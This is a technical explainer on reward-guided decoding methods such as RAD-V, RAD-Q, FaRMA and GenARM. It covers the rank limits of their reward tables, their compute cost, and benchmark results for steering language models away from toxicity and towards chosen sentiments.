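The ranks are one less than multiples of 256 because Troshin and colleagues reserved one rank for the rows with a single known cell. At rank 255, the typical error is about 0.006 for toxicity and 0.018 for sentiment. At rank 767, both are below 0.001, close to the precision of 32-bit numbers. RAD's reward model had a typical error of about 0.12 on test comments, so limiting the rank to these values causes very little error compared with the model's error on new text.

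Much of this good fit follows from the tables being mostly empty, though. If the tokens are numbered from 1 to 50,000, a straight line exactly fits any row with two known cells, and every straight line is a mix of two patterns, a constant and the token numbers. A parabola fits any row with three known cells and adds the squares of the token numbers as a third pattern. In general, if no row has more than $c$ known cells, the minimal rank is at most $c$.

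A row of the Jigsaw table can have 768 known cells only if at least 768 comments begin with its prefix. With 2 million comments, at most about 2,600 prefixes of any given length are that common. The other rows together have a minimal rank of 767 or less, even if the labels are random. The curves used to prove this put meaningless rewards in the unknown cells, because the tokens are numbered arbitrarily. A close fit to the known cells at rank 767 is therefore weak evidence about the rewards that matter during generation, most of which are in cells the data never filled. Troshin and colleagues acknowledge that the true table, fully observed, might not have a low rank.

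A row with one known cell contains no information about the differences in reward between candidates, and only these differences change the token probabilities. A guide that copied the known value across each such row would fit the data perfectly but would not steer at all. A guide can learn the differences only by comparing rows, for instance by finding that comments with "stupid" in one place tend to have higher labels than comments with "kind" in a similar place.

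In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) deal with this problem when training a small model to rank complete responses. They generate many responses to each prompt and rescale the target scores so that they average zero for that prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores wouldn't change which response ranks first, and after the rescaling the model no longer uses capacity to predict that constant. The same step wouldn't work for most prefixes in RAD's training data, because they have only one label, which would always become zero.

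### The rank of the learned tables

A trained guide can fill every cell of its table, so the table's rank can be measured directly. Troshin and colleagues drew random prefixes from the training data and ran RAD-V on each prefix followed by every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 runs per row. They then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a table into independent patterns and gives each a size, called its singular value. The rank is the number of patterns with a size above zero. Rounding errors make even superfluous patterns slightly larger than zero, so in practice researchers use the numerical rank, which counts only patterns above a small cutoff.

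For both tasks, the numerical rank tended to stay below the model's width as Troshin and colleagues added prefixes. (They give the width as 764, but GPT-2 Small's is 768, which is also consistent with the highest rank of 767 in the completion test.) This is better evidence than the completion errors because the rows include rewards for tokens that never followed those prefixes in the training data. RAD-V can produce tables of higher rank, but it did not do so here. They attribute this partly to training on sparse data, which makes a low-rank solution easier to learn. The measurement therefore describes the tables that RAD-V learns, and a better reward model trained on richer data might learn tables of higher rank.

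The cutoff matters too. Troshin and colleagues used the default of two common software libraries, which is

$$\max(m, n) \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \sigma_1$$

for a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\varepsilon$ is the relative precision of the number format. With 50,000 columns and 32-bit numbers, the cutoff is about 0.6% of the largest singular value. Suppose the largest pattern is a reward of 0.2 in every cell, which has no effect on steering. A pattern just below the cutoff then changes a typical cell by only 0.0012, or a logit by 0.12 at β = 100. That is negligible, but a thousand such patterns would together change a typical logit by almost 4. If the calculation used 32-bit numbers, a low numerical rank doesn't rule out that the patterns it leaves out affect the choice of token.

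Troshin and colleagues trained RAD-V and RAD-Q on a synthetic table with 1,024 rows and the same pattern as the names example. RAD-V's squared error fell below $5 \times 10^{-6}$, while RAD-Q's stayed above $10^{-4}$. They conclude that RAD-V, unlike RAD-Q, can represent a table whose rank exceeds the model's width.

RAD-Q can't fit this table exactly, but its limited rank doesn't explain the size of its error, because a table of rank 512 could do far better. We can build one by dividing the names into 512 neighbouring pairs, filling in each pair as in the small table with Ada and Ben but with 1,000 and 0.001, and putting zeros everywhere else. Each pair contributes one pattern, so the rank is 512, and the mean squared error over the 524,800 known cells is about $10^{-9}$. Training may have missed such solutions because they require rewards of 1,000 in unknown cells. Troshin and colleagues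 also kept the token vectors frozen in their main experiments, and if they did so here, training could not adjust RAD-Q's patterns freely.

### The softmax bottleneck

Language models have a similar limit. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) consider a table of the true log-probabilities of next tokens, with a row for each prefix and a column for each token. A language model computes each logit as the dot product of a prefix vector and a token vector, so the rank of its table of logits is at most its width $d$. Adding a constant to a whole row of logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the model's table can differ from the true one by a constant in each row. Yang and colleagues prove that adding such constants changes the rank by at most 1. If the true table has a rank above $d + 1$, the model must therefore get some probabilities wrong, however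 powerful its other layers are.

The same result limits the objection about constant rows. Subtracting each row's average from RAD-V's table would change its exact rank by at most 1, so constants can't make a high exact rank look low. They can make a completion error look small, and they raise the cutoff for the numerical rank by enlarging the largest singular value.

Yang and colleagues conjectured that the true table for natural language has a high rank. They noted, for example, that "korea" often follows "north" in international news but rarely does in a textbook on US domestic history. They also doubted that a few hundred basic patterns could generate all everyday meanings. They therefore averaged several softmax distributions, which removes the limit on rank because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into products. This lowered the perplexity of recurrent language models by up to 3.6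 points from the best earlier results.

Recent evidence is less favourable to the conjecture. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares language models with next-token frequencies counted in text. Logit tables of the same rank as the models' own fitted these frequencies much more closely than even the largest trained models did, so the models' poorer fit was not due to their rank. The paper leaves open whether this would hold with more prefixes, which matters because a table with few rows always has a low rank.

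Trained language models also show low-rank structure that their last layer doesn't force. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends each row with the model's logits after many possible continuations. These longer rows are still approximately linear combinations of a few others, and relationships found with one set of continuations carry over to a very different set. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) defines this property for logits with their average subtracted, which doesn't change the softmax output.

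A low rank also restricts the most likely tokens less than one might expect. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision. They cite a 2026 result by Basri and Jacobs that extends this to distributions truncated to several likely tokens. RAD also truncates its distributions, so at k = 20 only 20 cells of each row affect the draw. The 20 corresponding token vectors, of width 768, are almost certainly linearly independent, and therefore for any 20 rewards there is a prefix vector that produces them. If two candidates have nearly identical vectors but need different rewards, that prefix vector must have a very large norm, so it may be hard for a network to learn.

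Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck does most harm during training. For each prefix, the loss gives a direction of improvement for every logit, which amounts to tens of thousands of numbers. The output layer reduces these to $d$ numbers before passing them back to the other layers. In five families of language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen 3, this step lost 95% to 99% of the signal, measured by its length as a vector.

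They tested the effect on eight models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss with about one sixteenth of the training text. In another experiment, the texts repeated one random token. A network of width 576 could in principle learn this for any vocabulary, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it failed at every learning rate they tried.

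RAD-Q's failure on the synthetic table may be a similar case, in which a good low-rank solution exists but training doesn't find it. Godey and Artzi's measurements don't apply directly, because they concern the usual language-model loss, which involves every token in the vocabulary, while RAD's squared error involves only the token that came next.

### Other factorised reward models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also write rewards as sums of products, but most use a table of users and responses. In *LoRe* (2025), each row belongs to a user and each column to a complete response. There are far too many possible responses to store the table, so a network computes a few basis rewards for any response, and each user has a short list of weights for them. For a new user, the program learns only those weights, from a handful of comparisons. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward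 Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), earlier methods of this kind estimate each user's weights in isolation but treat them as exact.

These methods avoid the problem of constant rows because they learn from comparisons between responses. A table that gave all responses the same reward for a given user would predict a 50% chance for each of that user's comparisons and fit the data badly. However, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) points out that the patterns are not unique, because one can mix them in many ways and adjust the weights to get the same table. A single pattern therefore need not correspond to a recognisable quality such as brevity. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tries to make the result easier to interpret by separating the preferences users share from those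 on which they differ.

Two methods from 2026 are closer to RAD because they score individual tokens. *SyRuP* (2026) steers a model towards following its system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer. At each step it computes one vector for the text so far and uses it to derive a reward for every candidate token.

Ma and colleagues also use their ranking model for guided decoding. It takes the base model's internal vectors as input instead of the text, so it needs only 1 to 30 million parameters. When the base model's next-token prediction is uncertain, the program calculates which change to the current vector would raise the predicted ranking score fastest. Multiplying that direction by the base model's output layer gives an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary. The rank of the table of adjustments can't exceed the base model's width, for the same reason as with RAD-Q.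 On nine personalisation datasets, this method generated only one response and achieved part of the improvement that came from generating many and keeping the highest-scoring one.

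## Scoring every possible next token in one pass

RAD-V passes each candidate token through all its layers, so the compute it needs depends on the number of candidates. With k candidates at each of m steps, it makes km predictions. If it had to reread the whole text for every prediction, the number of tokens processed would grow with km². A 20-token continuation with k = 20 would then require processing 4,200 tokens, not counting the prompt.

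Deng and Raffel avoid most of this work by caching. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the vectors it computes for earlier tokens don't change when a new token is added. The program stores these vectors and computes new ones only for each candidate, which reduces the total to km, or 400 tokens. This doesn't work for guides that process text in both directions, because each new token changes the vectors of all the earlier ones. But memory use grows with k, and copying the stored vectors slows generation.

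### What each guide costs

Deng and Raffel estimate the remaining computation by counting arithmetic operations. A transformer with $n$ layers and width $d$ has about $12nd^2$ weights, excluding embeddings, and needs about two operations per weight for each token. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives 85 million weights and 0.17 billion operations per token, or 3.40 billion for 20 candidates. GPT-2 Large needs 1.42 billion operations to produce a token without guidance, so RAD-V raises the total to 3.4 times that amount. LLaMA 65B needs 128.85 billion, so the same guide adds less than 3%.

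The last row of the table shows the result of their formula for RAD-Q. The last two columns give the total compute for generation as a multiple of the compute for unguided generation.

| Guide | Scoring model | Tokens read per step | Extra operations (billions) | With GPT-2 Large | With LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | GPT-2 Medium | 2 | 1.21 | 1.9 | 1.01 |
| DExperts | Two GPT-2 Large models | 2 | 2.83 | 3.0 | 1.02 |
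| RAD-V, k = 20 | GPT-2 Small | 20 | 3.40 | 3.4 | 1.03 |
| RAD-Q | GPT-2 Small | 1 | 0.17 | 1.1 | 1.001 |

Troshin and colleagues count one token per step for GeDi, but the correct count is two because GeDi runs its model once under each label. DExperts requires so much computation mainly because its two guides are as large as the base model. Using two GPT-2 Small models instead would reduce its total to about 1.2.

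Deng and Raffel report that PPLM takes 4.0 times the compute of unguided generation with either base model, since its extra computation runs on the base model. They count one gradient update per token. With the 3 to 10 updates that Dathathri and colleagues describe, the same calculation gives 10 to 31 times the unguided compute.

RAD-V needs much more computation as k grows. With 200 candidates, the number FUDGE uses, running GPT-2 Large with RAD-V would take 25 times as much computation as running it alone. Scoring the whole vocabulary would take about 6,000 times as much. RAD-Q processes one token per step regardless of k.

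The 3% figure for LLaMA 65B also somewhat understates RAD-V's overhead because it assumes a GPT-2 guide. Deng and Raffel recommend a guide from the base model's family, and Troshin and colleagues use TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters. With that guide and k = 20, RAD-V would multiply the computation by about four for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and by about 1.3 for LLaMA 65B. RAD-Q would multiply it by about 1.2 and 1.02, respectively.

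A graphics processor can handle several candidates in parallel, so running time doesn't depend only on the number of operations. Troshin and colleagues also timed both guides on one graphics processor, and RAD-V still took longer per token.

### A baseline and a token term

RAD-Q reads only the prefix $x$ and turns it into a vector $h(x)$ of $d$ numbers. The reward for a next token $v$ is

$$\hat r(v \mid x) = \langle h(x), w\rangle + \langle h(x), W e(v)\rangle$$

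where $\langle a, b \rangle$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term, the baseline, is a score for the prefix alone. The second predicts how much the token $v$ will change that score. The vector $e(v)$ is the one that the pretrained language model already uses for token $v$ in its output layer. Training adds only the vector $w$ and the $d \times d$ matrix $W$, about 590,000 numbers for GPT-2 Small, and adjusts the layers that compute $h(x)$.

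Suppose $d = 2$, the guide predicts toxicity, and the prefix "you are" gives $h = (0.5, 1)$. With $w = (0.2, 0.3)$, the baseline is 0.4.

| Next token | $We(v)$ | Token term | Predicted toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | (−0.2, −0.1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| late | (0.2, −0.1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| stupid | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The network ran once, and each further token costs only one more dot product.

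The two terms combine into $\langle h(x), w + We(v)\rangle$, a dot product of two vectors of length $d$, so the rank of RAD-Q's reward matrix can't exceed $d$, even with the baseline.

The baseline has no effect on sampling, because it adds the same 0.4 to all three tokens. It helps in training, though, because a comment's label often depends largely on the earlier tokens. After "you idiot, you always", nearly every next token belongs to a comment with a high toxicity label. The baseline can account for that shared high score, which leaves the token term to learn the differences between tokens. Without a baseline, $W$ would have to produce the same high number from each of 50,000 different token vectors.

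Troshin and colleagues keep the token vectors frozen, hoping the guide will generalise better to tokens it rarely saw in training. Words with similar vectors then get similar rewards, so a rare insult can get a high toxicity score because its vector resembles those of common insults. Freezing the vectors also makes the guide somewhat less flexible, since training can only recombine the patterns already in the pretrained vectors.

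### Pulling unseen tokens towards the baseline

Most cells of the reward matrix have no training data, so their scores depend on how the network generalises. When steering is strong, even small errors in these scores can change which token the program picks.

To limit such errors, Troshin and colleagues draw one token at random from the vocabulary at every prefix position in training and penalise the square of its token term. This pushes the scores of unrelated tokens towards the baseline. When every token has the baseline score, the base model's probabilities stay the same, so the penalty trains RAD-Q not to alter them where it has learned nothing.

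The random draw is equally likely to pick any token, so it picks each one about once in 50,000 positions. A common word appears in the comments far more often than that, so its labels outweigh the penalty. The penalty mainly affects rare words, probably including some insults.

When Troshin and colleagues removed the penalty from a distilled RAD-Q, either alone or together with the baseline, toxicity fell by a similar amount but the text became slightly less fluent. The penalty also lowered the rank of the learned reward matrix.

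Two other design changes made little difference in tests on 1,000 prompts. Replacing the squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gave a slightly worse trade-off between toxicity and fluency. A non-linear network performed about as well as the linear token term, so the researchers recommend the simpler linear term.

### Learning from labels or from RAD-V

RAD-Q can learn from the original labels with RAD's weighted squared error. It can also learn by distillation, with a trained RAD-V as the teacher. The loss is then

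$$L = \big(\hat r(v \mid x) - \tilde r(xv)\big)^2$$

where $\tilde r(xv)$ is the teacher's score for the prefix with $v$ appended. For GPT-2, the teachers were Deng and Raffel's own reward models. The texts were the Jigsaw comments for toxicity and the Amazon reviews for sentiment, and the penalty on random tokens applied in both kinds of training.

Distillation removes conflicts between the labels of comments that share an opening, because the teacher has already averaged these labels into one fixed score for each prefix and token. Troshin and colleagues suggest that this is why their distilled guides did slightly better overall. The distillation loss uses only the tokens that followed each prefix in the data, although the teacher could have scored others too.

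### RAD-Q and RAD-V on toxicity

Comparing the two guides at the same β can mislead, because a guide whose scores vary less steers less strongly. A fairer comparison sets β separately for each guide so that the texts are equally fluent. The next table compares them this way for GPT-2 Large with k = 20, using figures from Troshin and colleagues, who collected the toxicity scores in June and July 2024. Values marked ≈ are linear interpolations between neighbouring settings of β.

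| Perplexity | Average maximum toxicity, RAD-V | Average maximum toxicity, distilled RAD-Q | Toxic rate, RAD-V | Toxic rate, distilled RAD-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 0.096 |
| 12.0 | ≈ 0.198 | 0.212 | ≈ 0.019 | 0.043 |
| 12.7 | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| 15.0 | 0.115 | ≈ 0.128 | 0.002 | ≈ 0.009 |

In the third row, both guides use β = 100. Average maximum toxicity differs by only 0.011, but the toxic rate is almost four times as high with RAD-Q. Out of 10,000 prompts, about 190 led to at least one toxic continuation with RAD-Q, compared with about 50 with RAD-V. This gap is too large to be sampling noise. RAD-Q lowers toxicity nearly as much on average but prevents fewer of the worst cases.

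Distillation is more likely than the limit on rank to explain most of the gap, because a RAD-Q trained on labels has the same limit and a much smaller gap. At a perplexity of 12.3, its toxic rate is 0.014, compared with about 0.011 for RAD-V and 0.033 for the distilled version. At stronger settings, however, the RAD-Q trained on labels loses fluency faster than the other two. Its perplexity reaches 25 at β = 200, where the distilled version is still below 16.

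The distilled guide, RAD-Q, compares more favorably with RAD-V on other measures. When Troshin and colleagues rescored the texts with an open toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa, the toxic rates at β = 100 were 0.070 for RAD-Q and 0.052 for RAD-V, a ratio of about 1.3 instead of 4. RAD-Q also stays closer to the unguided text under strong steering, as measured by MAUVE. At β = 200, the two guides have nearly the same average maximum toxicity, and MAUVE is 0.88 for RAD-Q and 0.84 for RAD-V.

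The LLaMA-2 experiments used TinyLLaMA for both guides. RAD-V again does better under moderate steering. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 50, it has lower toxicity than RAD-Q (0.162 against 0.181) and slightly lower perplexity. The advantage shrinks as steering gets stronger. At a perplexity of about 25, both guides have an average maximum toxicity of 0.142, with toxic rates of 0.010 for RAD-Q and about 0.007 for RAD-V. The 13-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern, and at a perplexity of 37 RAD-Q has a slightly lower average maximum toxicity (0.108 against about 0.116).

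### RAD-Q and RAD-V on sentiment

The order changes when the task is to continue negative prompts positively. At β = 10, RAD-V turns 20% of continuations positive and distilled RAD-Q only 13%, but RAD-Q's text is also more fluent, and at equal perplexity the two are about level. With stronger steering the distilled guide pulls ahead. These are the settings closest to a perplexity of 20, for GPT-2 Large with k = 20:

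| Guide | β | Perplexity | Positive rate, negative prompts | Positive rate, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-V | 40 | 20.4 | 48.5% | 95.7% |
| RAD-Q, distilled | 60 | 20.1 | 55.3% | 97.9% |
| RAD-Q, trained on labels | 50 | 20.1 | 43.2% | 95.7% |

Surprisingly, the student does better than its teacher despite having a more limited architecture. Steering RAD-V more strongly, by raising β from 50 to 60, adds only two percentage points here, while perplexity rises from 24 to 28. At such settings the program nearly always picks the candidate with the highest reward, so it also follows RAD-V's errors. RAD-Q may make fewer large errors on unusual tokens because it was trained with the penalty and RAD-V was not. Training RAD-V with a similar penalty would show whether the architecture or the training explains the difference.

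Troshin and colleagues conclude that RAD-Q performs "on par" with RAD-V. That is fair for the overall trade-off between control and fluency, and the distilled RAD-Q even does better than RAD-V on sentiment. On GPT-2, however, RAD-Q has a worse toxic rate. An application that can't tolerate rare abusive outputs has some reason to accept the extra computation of RAD-V, or to train RAD-Q on labels and steer moderately.

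RAD-Q can score 40 candidates with almost the same compute as 20, but this saving turned out to matter little because the extra candidates make the text less fluent, as they do with RAD-V. With k = 40 and β = 100, distilled RAD-Q reached an average maximum toxicity of 0.158 at a perplexity of 16.3. With k = 20 and β = 200, it reached 0.117 at a perplexity of 15.8.

RAD-Q also had a better trade-off than DExperts when both used top-k sampling with k = 20. DExperts also scores the vocabulary in one pass per model, so the difference probably comes from training RAD-Q on rewards instead of next-word prediction, as Troshin and colleagues suggest.

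### FaRMA

FaRMA, by Rashid and colleagues, applies one-pass scoring to human preferences between responses. Its reward model has the architecture of an ordinary language model, but it outputs a reward for each vocabulary token instead of a logit.

FaRMA took 2.99 seconds to summarize a Reddit post, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier reward-guided methods. The base model and the reward model were both built from Llama 3.2 1B, so a call to either takes about the same time. The table gives the average number of calls per summary and the total time for 100 summaries.

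| Method | Base model calls | Reward model calls | Minutes for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 60 | 597 | 32 |
| PARGS | 58 | 584 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | 60 | 603 | 29 |
| CARDS | 305 | 33 | 17 |
| FaRMA | 53 | 53 | 5 |

CARDS instead saves reward model calls by generating a stretch of text, scoring it, and trying again if the reward is too low, which takes many more calls to the base model. In all five rows, the average time per call is just under 0.03 seconds. Scoring ten candidates thus took about ten times as long as scoring one, which suggests that these implementations gained little from parallel processing.

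Unguided generation took two minutes, so even FaRMA more than doubled the time. A smaller reward model reduces this overhead but also the benefit. In a dialogue task with a 2.8-billion-parameter base model, halving the size of the reward model cut the time for 50 responses from five minutes to three. The average reward fell from 1.80 to 1.41, compared with 1.18 without guidance. CARDS had an average reward of 1.92, slightly higher than FaRMA with the full-size reward model, but took 20 minutes. With standard errors of almost 0.2, that difference in reward is too small to show which method is better.

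CARDS also produced much less varied text than FaRMA. Rashid and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In the dialogue task, the overlap was 0.86 for CARDS and 0.24 for FaRMA.

### GenARM: log-probabilities as rewards

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use a language model's own log-probabilities as rewards. The reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

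$$r(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_r$ is a small language model that learns from pairs of responses. Training raises the total for the preferred response relative to the total for the rejected one, using the Bradley-Terry loss. During generation, the program adds $\beta \log \pi_r(v \mid x)$ to the base model's logit for each token $v$, so one pass through the guide covers the whole vocabulary. (The original formula writes $1/\beta$ for the steering strength.)

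As with ARGS, the loss applies only to complete responses, and Rashid and colleagues proved that such a loss can leave the scores of fragments arbitrary. Using log-probabilities as token rewards restricts these scores, because no log-probability is above zero and the probabilities after each prefix must sum to one. If training fixed the relative total rewards of all possible responses, only one set of next-token probabilities would match them. But preference data covers very few responses, so the fragment scores still depend heavily on how the network generalises.

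Because GenARM's rewards are log-probabilities, its guide can change the output even before training. An untrained RAD-Q that gives all tokens the baseline score changes nothing, but an untrained GenARM guide is still a language model and favours words that are already likely. If the guide is a copy of the base model and β = 1, adding its log-probabilities squares every probability before rescaling. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02, which makes the text more predictable without bringing it closer to anyone's preferences.

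### The dispute over rank

Xu and colleagues also prove that log-probabilities are flexible enough to guide a frozen model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model could produce under the RLHF objective. A short calculation shows why this is plausible. Let $p$ be the base model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the probabilities wanted at that point. If the guide outputs

$$\pi_r(v \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{q(v \mid x)}{p(v \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

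then multiplying $p$ by $\pi_r^\beta$ and rescaling gives exactly $q$. A suitable guide therefore exists for every target, as long as it can output any distribution after any prefix.

Troshin and colleagues accept the result but object to that assumption. A real guide has a fixed width $d$, so the softmax bottleneck limits it as it does any language model. If the table of required log-probabilities has a rank above $d + 1$, the guide cannot reproduce it exactly, however long it is trained.

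Both claims are correct, because one is about guides of unlimited capacity and the other is about guides of fixed width. In practice, the fixed width matters only if real preferences need more patterns than the guide has. RAD-Q's results suggest that toxicity and sentiment mostly don't. Xu and colleagues work with broader preferences, such as helpfulness, but they also use larger guides. They steered a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter guide, and a LLaMA model of the guide's size has a width of 4,096.

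However, Troshin and colleagues report that when Han and colleagues compared both designs for their value-augmented sampling, the one that reads each candidate did better. That result doesn't show that rank was the reason, because a guide that reads the candidate can also process it together with the prefix in every layer, which may make the task easier to learn.

The proof by Xu and colleagues has another limitation, which doesn't depend on rank. It shows that the right scores exist, but training with the preference loss may produce different ones, because that loss compares complete responses without reference to the base model, whereas the ideal guide above depends on $p$.

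### Several attributes at once

Users may want text that is helpful, harmless and funny in different proportions. GenARM trains a separate guide for each attribute and adds their weighted log-probabilities, so three attributes require three passes per token. *PARM* (2025) replaces these with a single guide that keeps separate parameters for each attribute and blends them according to the user's weights before generation starts.

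Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, remove the separate parameters too. They turn a description of each attribute into a vector and average these vectors using the user's weights. From the average, a small network computes two lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\eta$, which adjust the features $h'$ that all attributes share:

$$\tilde h = (1 + \gamma) \odot h' + \eta$$

$\odot$ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. If $\gamma$ and $\eta$ are zero, the features don't change. Because the weights are fixed for a given user, the program can build the adjustment into the guide's parameters in advance, so it adds no computation per token.

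Xie and colleagues compared the three methods with a 13-billion-parameter base model, 7-billion-parameter guides and three attributes. The table's quality score is the hypervolume, which measures how large a range of reward combinations a method covers as the user's weights change, so higher is better.

| Method | Guides run per token | Seconds for 128 tokens | Trained parameters (millions) | Hypervolume |
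|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 3 | 18.61 | 18.87 | 97.4 |
| PARM | 1 | 8.69 | 6.29 | 119.2 |
| UniARM | 1 | 8.69 | 6.29 | 125.6 |

The time saving comes from running one guide instead of three, which PARM already did. UniARM modestly improves quality over PARM without taking longer. The gain was larger in a test with only helpfulness and harmlessness and a 7-billion-parameter base model, where UniARM reached a hypervolume of 129.2 and PARM reached 109.0. Open-source reward models both labelled the training pairs and scored the generated responses, so these figures partly measure how closely a guide matches those reward models.

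RAD-Q could also handle several attributes in one pass. For toxicity, Troshin and colleagues trained it on seven labels, including insults, threats and identity attacks, with a separate $w$ and $W$ for each and a shared prefix vector. They used only the general toxicity score during generation. Adding the other scores, each with its own steering strength, would take one more matrix multiplication per label but no further pass through the network.

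## Results on toxicity and sentiment

On the standard toxicity test in 2023, RAD reduced toxicity more than any earlier guide. It was also the best guide at turning negative prompts positive, but at turning positive prompts negative, it beat DExperts only with a larger set of candidates.

### Toxicity with GPT-2 Large

In their 2023 tests, Deng and Raffel rescored the texts produced with the older guides, so the toxicity figures below are comparable. All guides steer GPT-2 Large, and RAD uses β = 100.

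| Guide | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.257 | 11.31 |
| PPLM | 0.376 | 0.240 | 32.58 |
| GeDi | 0.242 | 0.055 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 0.021 | 32.41 |
| Rectification | 0.180 | 0.014 | 25.12 |
| RAD, k = 20 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 |
| RAD, k = 50 | 0.146 | 0.004 | 18.97 |

Without a guide, about 2,570 of 10,000 harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. DExperts reduced this number to about 210, rectification to 140 and RAD to 50. PPLM had almost no effect on toxicity.

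Raising k from 20 to 50 barely changes RAD's toxicity but increases perplexity by 38%.

### The cost of stronger steering

The next table shows the results as β increases, with k fixed at 20. The MAUVE values come from Troshin and colleagues, who reran the same reward model in 2024. Their toxicity scores differed from the 2023 scores by at most 0.001 at every β.

| β | Average maximum toxicity | Toxic rate | Perplexity | Dist-2 | MAUVE |
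|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 0.211 | 0.026 | 12.69 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.002 | 15.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Raising β to 100 increases perplexity by only 9%, leaves diversity unchanged, and reduces the number of prompts with a toxic continuation from 760 to 50 in 10,000. Raising β from 100 to 300 reduces that number by about 40 more, but it increases perplexity by another 46% and lowers MAUVE to 0.69. At β = 300, a reward difference of 0.05 multiplies the odds between two candidates by about 3 million, so the base model's probabilities have little effect on which of the 20 candidates is chosen.

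Some prompts remain difficult even with strong steering. In one example from Troshin and colleagues, the prompt describes a woman receiving text messages from her attacker and breaks off after "If I". When RAD-Q guided GPT-2 Large at β = 50, the worst of the 25 continuations was still a death threat, with a toxicity score of 0.89. At β = 300, the worst one began "ever have the opportunity to meet with anyone in real life" and scored 0.24. The most likely ways to finish such a sentence are threats, so a method that only reranks likely tokens needs strong steering to avoid them.

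### Sentiment in both directions

The numbers below, from Deng and Raffel, are positive rates in percent for GPT-2 Large, with perplexity in brackets. Each perplexity covers both prompt sets for a steering direction.

| Guide | Negative prompts, steered positive | Neutral prompts, steered positive | Positive prompts, steered negative | Neutral prompts, steered negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (11.4) | 50.0 | 99.1 (11.4) | 50.0 |
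| PPLM | 8.7 (142.1) | 52.7 | 89.7 (181.7) | 39.1 |
| GeDi | 26.8 (58.4) | 86.0 | 39.6 (84.1) | 8.7 |
| DExperts | 36.4 (25.8) | 94.5 | 36.0 (45.9) | 3.8 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 20 | 35.2 (14.6) | 92.7 | 57.2 (15.4) | 10.5 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 60 | 53.2 (25.1) | 96.6 | 44.8 (25.5) | 5.5 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 30 | 52.3 (25.0) | 95.4 | 36.2 (26.5) | 6.5 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 60 | 63.6 (39.2) | 97.0 | 28.8 (40.1) | 4.5 |

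Neutral prompts are easy to steer. Even DExperts makes 94.5% of their continuations positive, which leaves little room for improvement. The methods differ more on negative prompts. At a perplexity of about 25, RAD makes just over half of the continuations positive, compared with 36% for DExperts.

One pair of continuations illustrates the differences in perplexity. The prompt was "Meanwhile the iron and lead", and the goal was a positive tone. GeDi generated "gathered, our new friends danced, jests were merrily spiced", which is cheerful but has little to do with the prompt. RAD generated "industries, which provide a great deal of economic and social support", which stays on the subject.

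RAD with k = 20 is worse than GeDi and DExperts at steering positive prompts towards negative sentiment, although its text is more fluent. With k = 50 and β = 30, it matches DExperts at a much lower perplexity, and raising β to 60 makes it better than DExperts. On neutral prompts, DExperts has the lowest positive rate, at 3.8% compared with 4.5% for RAD's strongest setting.

### Why RAD stalls with 20 candidates

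With k = 20, raising β from 10 to 60 in steps of 10 lowers the positive rate on positive prompts from 73.3% to 57.2%, 50.0%, 47.0%, 45.5% and 44.8%. Each drop is about half the one before, so the rate would probably stay near 44% no matter how far β was raised.

The limit of 20 candidate tokens explains most of this. Once the program always picks the highest-reward candidate, a larger β can't change the choice. If all 20 candidates continue a cheerful sentence in a positive way, the guide has no negative word to promote. This is probably common with prompts selected for their positive continuations.

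At β = 60, raising the number of candidates k from 20 to 50 lowers the positive rate by 16 percentage points. This suggests that errors in the reward model don't explain the plateau. With such errors, the program might keep choosing words that the reward model scores as negative but the test's classifier doesn't, and adding candidates shouldn't help much.

The limit k matters less when steering towards positive sentiment than towards negative. At a perplexity of 25, k = 20 with strong steering and k = 50 with moderate steering turn almost the same share of negative prompts positive. When steering towards negative sentiment, the k = 50 setting does better by more than eight points.

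### Top-k against nucleus sampling

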